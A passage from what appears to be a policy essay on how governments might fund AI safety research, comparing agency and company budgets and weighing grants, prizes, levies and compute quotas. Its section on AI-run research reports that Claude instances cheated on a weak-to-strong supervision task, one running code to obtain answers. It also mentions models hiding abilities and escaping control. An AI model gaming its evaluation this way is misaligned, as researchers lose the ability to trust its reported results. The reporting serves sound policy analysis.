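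| Kraprayoon | Consortium, fast grants and a fellowship | 5 to 10 percent of agencies' AI research money, to start |

### What "on a par" could mean

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on guardrail research. Lee cites an estimate of $100 million to $200 million a year worldwide, but it dates from 2023. Britain's AISI alone now has a budget of £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million, which is close to the low end of that range.

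Company spending on guardrail research is harder to count because the leading developers don't report it separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much went to safety research.

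Anthropic's total research and development budget for those six months was $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent, according to a chart from R&D World. At that rate, Anthropic will spend about $19.5 billion this year. If 5 percent of that went to safety research, that would be about $1 billion, more than ten times AISI's budget. Companies could therefore spend much more on safety research than the public sector does, even if it is a small share of their AI spending.

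Governments' own AI budgets are smaller but still large compared with their safety programs. In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up science with AI (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The National Science Foundation (NSF) says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI.

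| Yardstick | Amount | One third of it |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's yearly spending on AI | More than $700 million | About $230 million |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | About $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic's 2026 research and development, at its first-half rate | About $19.5 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Five developers spending as much as Anthropic (an illustration) | About $97 billion | About $32 billion |
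| Planned 2026 capital spending by the four largest US buyers | About $725 billion | About $240 billion |

The last row is the figure people quote most often, but it is the wrong one to compare with research funding. The Financial Times added up what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned, after their first-quarter results, to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Much of that equipment will run search, advertising, online shopping and other companies' software. It will also last for several years, so comparing the whole purchase with one year of research spending exaggerates the gap.

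The $725 billion also overlaps with the developers' own spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, so part of what they spend on data centers appears again in Anthropic's accounts. Guardrail research also doesn't need to grow with the number of data centers, since a method for detecting deception costs the same to invent whether a model runs on 10,000 chips or a million. A third of $725 billion would be about $240 billion, more than the roughly $200 billion a year the US government spends on all research and development.

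The fairest yardstick for government spending is the one in the *Science* paper, a share of each government's own AI research money, while company research budgets are a better guide to what companies should spend. In the United States, that share would be between a few hundred million dollars and about $2 billion a year, depending on which programs count. Even the low end would be many times what the federal government now spends on its testing institute. Congress could start at the low end and increase the amount as long as agencies were turning away good projects.

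### What governments already fund

Britain has the widest range of programs. AISI tests models, does its own research and gives grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), enough for at least 25 projects. The fund is open to researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world. DSIT (2025), the science and technology ministry, promised to give priority to work that would not otherwise happen, which steers the money away from research that companies would pay for themselves.

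AISI's Alignment Project supports research on keeping AI systems under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from the British and Canadian governments, charities and companies including Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers can get up to £1 million each and computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had chosen 60 projects from about 800 applications. It is too early to judge the results.

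The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky ideas, gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI. In this approach, engineers write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will work, such as an electricity grid, and state what must never happen there. The AI proposes an action along with a proof that it is safe. A small checking program, simple enough for people to trust, rejects any action without a valid proof.

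This approach could produce much stronger guarantees than testing, but only where people can describe the setting mathematically. They can do this for an electricity grid, which follows well-understood physical laws. Nobody knows how to write a mathematical model for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything, so the program is unlikely to soon solve the problem of chatbots giving advice on weapons.

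The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a partnership between the intelligence agencies, universities and industry. It began with £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add more, as Sims reported for Security Matters.

In October 2026 the government announced a much larger package of about £600 million, including another £120 million for AISI. The package also includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £65 million for tracking diseases and developing countermeasures, and £130 million for cyber defense, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Smaller sums go to robotics companies, a chip design academy and regional AI projects, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*.

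Whether this package meets the one-third target depends on which spending counts. AISI's share is about a fifth. Including the biosecurity and cyber money raises the share to about two thirds, or £415 million, and the *Science* paper does count defenses against AI-assisted attacks. But the narrower figure is more relevant here, because a better vaccine program is not a guardrail on a model.

The UK's other AI research money is mostly for capabilities and applications. It includes up to £60 million over six years for two new AI research labs, according to the government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists up to £137 million for using AI in scientific discovery and £36 million for a supercomputer upgrade. AISI is well funded compared with these programmes.

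The United States spends much less on guardrails, even though most frontier developers are American. CAISI's predecessor could spend at most $10 million in 2024, and the FRONTIER Act dropped the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorized for a new AI office.

NSF's main program in this area was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it launched in 2023 with the charity Open Philanthropy. They planned to spend $20 million, and the first awards totaled $10.9 million. Spread over two years, the full $20 million would equal about 1.4 percent of NSF's AI spending, although some other NSF grants also support safety work.

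The outlook for federal research funding in 2027 is poor. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day the White House announced the Genesis money, its senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall funding was set to fall next year. But Congress can depart from the administration's request. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and Congress gave it about $8.75 billion.

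Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests putting CAISI's funding into a bill that a president would find it hard to veto, such as one that keeps the government open. This looks more achievable than most of the regulation before Congress because it imposes no new duties on companies. Wiblin also mentions the yearly defense bill, which could authorize the spending, but an appropriations bill would still have to supply the money.

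### Grants, prizes and other ways to pay

| Method | Who pays, and when | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Government, in advance | Open questions, such as why models deceive | Government pays even if nothing comes of the work |
| Prizes | Government, after success | Problems with a clear score | Entrants carry the cost until they win |
| Purchase commitments | Government, on delivery | Products that have no market yet | Officials must define the product years ahead |
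| Research consortia | Government and companies together | Work that needs companies' models | Companies can steer the agenda |
| Shared compute | Government | Academics and small nonprofits | Chips become outdated quickly |
| Levy | Developers, continuously | Long-term funding | Needs a new law; income falls if development slows |

Grants suit research with unpredictable results, but they are usually slow. A normal federal grant can take most of a year to award, and by then a new generation of models may be out. Kraprayoon recommends NSF's small fast-track grants, citing a finding that an earlier version of the program led to transformative results in more than 10 percent of projects. His proposed fellowship would hire researchers for fixed terms to award such grants, and would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants.

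Prizes work when anyone can check who won. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. In the August 2025 final, the entrants' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones. The winning team received $4 million. A similar prize could go to a filter that survives 1,000 hours of expert attack, but not to an "aligned" model, because judges would have no way to tell whether a model qualified.

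A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries at a subsidized price, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. Kraprayoon suggests the same approach for data centers secure enough to train large AI models. The government could promise to rent the first one that its own hackers could not break into within six months, and would owe nothing if no company built one that passed this test.

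Under Kraprayoon's plan, DARPA and NSF would lead a research consortium, and companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, the companies would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and full commercial rights. The government could use the results for its own purposes. These terms may favor companies too much, because a guardrail only protects the public if every developer can use it. Congress could require the consortium to publish its methods unless publication would help attackers.

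Many outside researchers need computing power more than cash. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics some access to large computers. Renting 1,000 advanced chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million. Those chips would be plenty for many experiments on monitors, filters and small models, though not enough to train a frontier model.

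A levy would make developers pay for guardrail research. If Anthropic's computing spending continued at its first-half rate, a 1 percent charge on it would raise about $180 million a year, twice AISI's annual budget. Revenue would grow as companies spent more on AI. But a pause in development would cut that revenue just when researchers most needed time and money to improve the guardrails. The government could cover the shortfall by building up a reserve in years when revenue was high.

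The alternative to a levy is a law requiring each developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed one. A minimum share keeps the work close to the best models but leaves the company in charge of it. OpenAI's record shows the weakness of voluntary commitments. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the responsible team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

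More computing power for safety research has to come from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a mathematical model to examine which use should give it up. In his starting case, a lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Taking more for safety from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capabilities research delays both better models and the day when the lab can hand its research chips over to customers.

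In the model, the second cost is large if customers could use all those chips, and in that case customers should pay. But they should not pay when a lab uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power for research, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan estimates that one lab, judging by its 2026 accounts, uses at least 73 percent for work other than serving paying customers. For such a lab, a levy on training and research would cost the public less than a levy on all computing.

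Gan also finds that safety research does more good early, because what researchers learn reduces every later risk. If a catastrophe has a 75 percent chance at full speed, extra safety work that reduces customers' services by 11.5 percent during the period of rapid progress cuts that chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The finding about timing is more robust than these percentages. The model calculates the lower figures, but the starting figures are assumptions, as is the idea that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge, which skeptics doubt.

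### Too few researchers

Public funding won't produce much guardrail research if few people are available to do it. AI companies pay far more than universities or governments, and a sudden increase in public grants might mostly raise the salaries of people already in the field. It could also draw good researchers out of company safety teams, where they have better models to work with.

AISI's Alignment Project funded only 60 of 800 applicants, which suggests that the shortage of researchers is less severe than it looks. Many of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but it would be surprising if no others deserved funding. Mathematicians, security engineers and specialists in testing aircraft or medical devices could also contribute without years of retraining.

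Training new researchers takes longer. Each of the two new British AI labs has £2 million for at least 10 doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. At that price, £100 million would train about 500 people, but a student who starts in 2027 would finish around 2030. Governments that want results sooner should put more of the early money into fellowships for people who already have doctorates.

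### Research that makes AI stronger as well as safer

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into ChatGPT. A government funding more research of this kind could speed up the AI development it was trying to make safer.

Lee responds that if a campaign added $1 billion to both safety and capabilities spending, safety spending would rise by 5 to 10 times its present level, while capabilities spending, at $200 billion to $600 billion, would rise by half a percent or less. This calculation leaves out how much a single idea can be worth. A safety method that made training 10 percent more efficient would be equivalent to tens of billions of dollars in extra capabilities spending.

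In Gan's model, fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless the work also advances capabilities. Governments can limit this problem by funding work that does little to make models smarter, such as stronger sandboxes, protection for model weights, tests for dangerous abilities and ways to check where chips are. Research on making models more reliable or better at following instructions advances capabilities much more, and companies already have commercial reasons to pay for it.

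### Access to frontier models

Outside researchers can test a closed model's filters through its public interface, but they can't use it to study the model's internal workings. The Foundation for American Innovation blames the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them largely on this lack of access.

Companies have started to offer access on their own terms. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's biosecurity work, which is more than AISI's share of the same package. The credits will probably cost the companies much less to provide. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so credits worth £200 million at normal prices might cost around £30 million. The cost is higher if the companies have to turn away paying customers, and Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing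 power.

Credits also give researchers the same access as customers, and a company can withdraw its offer after a disagreement. Congress could make deeper access a condition of federal contracts, or require it in the same law that gives government testers access before a model's release. Like government testers, researchers could work without taking copies of the weights.

Models with published weights are a partial substitute for access to closed ones. Researchers can examine their internals without permission, and recent ones trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Studies of how models hide their abilities or respond to retraining can often start with them. But outsiders can't use them to learn how the newest models behave, including those a company uses only internally.

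### Making taxpayers pay for companies' safety

Public funding could also spare rich companies from paying for safety work they can afford. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, so it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay for its sandboxes. If governments fund the work, companies may cut their own safety budgets by a similar amount, and total spending would barely rise.

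A developer should pay to make its own products safe, including monitoring its agents and securing its weights. Public money should pay for things that no single developer can supply credibly, such as tests that apply to every model, research on how agents from different companies interact, and checks on developers' claims. Those checks are needed because a company should not be the main source of evidence that its own tests work. Kraprayoon's division between what customers will and won't pay for is a good start, but this slightly different one is easier to apply.

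A levy removes most of this objection, because developers would pay for the public research too. Without one, agencies can follow the Challenge Fund's rule of giving priority to work that wouldn't happen otherwise, and require large companies to match any grant they receive.

Some people would go further and fund research instead of passing rules. A Semafor reporter argued in 2024 that officials would achieve more with basic research money than with a comprehensive AI bill. That argument was more persuasive when there was little for a law to enforce. Companies won't adopt a guardrail that slows a model or annoys customers just because it exists. If researchers made confidential computing work with a 10 percent loss of speed, a company racing its rivals would still have a reason to leave it out until a law required everyone to use it.

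### Research done by AI

Another objection is that governments could spend large sums training people for guardrail research that AI systems may soon do for a few dollars an hour.

In 2026, Anthropic compared its own researchers with copies of Claude on a problem known as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. People would be in a similar position if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. The researchers spent a week on existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing what they found, reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

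The result was less impressive outside the original task. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method while training one of its commercial models. The AI researchers also looked for ways to cheat. On some programming problems, for example, one ran the code to get the right answers, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher.

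Anthropic ran this study on its own models and chose a problem with an automatic score, which lets an AI system try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. Much guardrail research has no such score. Nobody can yet calculate how close a model is to escaping its developer's control, so an AI system told to reduce that risk would have no reliable score to improve. The cheating shows the danger of giving it an unreliable one instead.

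Developers will also use the same AI systems to improve capabilities, where progress is easier to measure and computing budgets are far larger. Capabilities could therefore pull further ahead of guardrails even as guardrail experiments get cheaper.

Public money should buy different things, though. At $18,000 a run, the $40 million that Kraprayoon wants for a yearly fellowship program would pay for more than 2,000 experiments like Anthropic's. Those experiments would need problems with scores that are hard to cheat, tests that the AI researchers never see, and people who can judge whether a surprising result is real. All three would be useful whether people or machines ended up doing most of the research, and governments could pay for them now.
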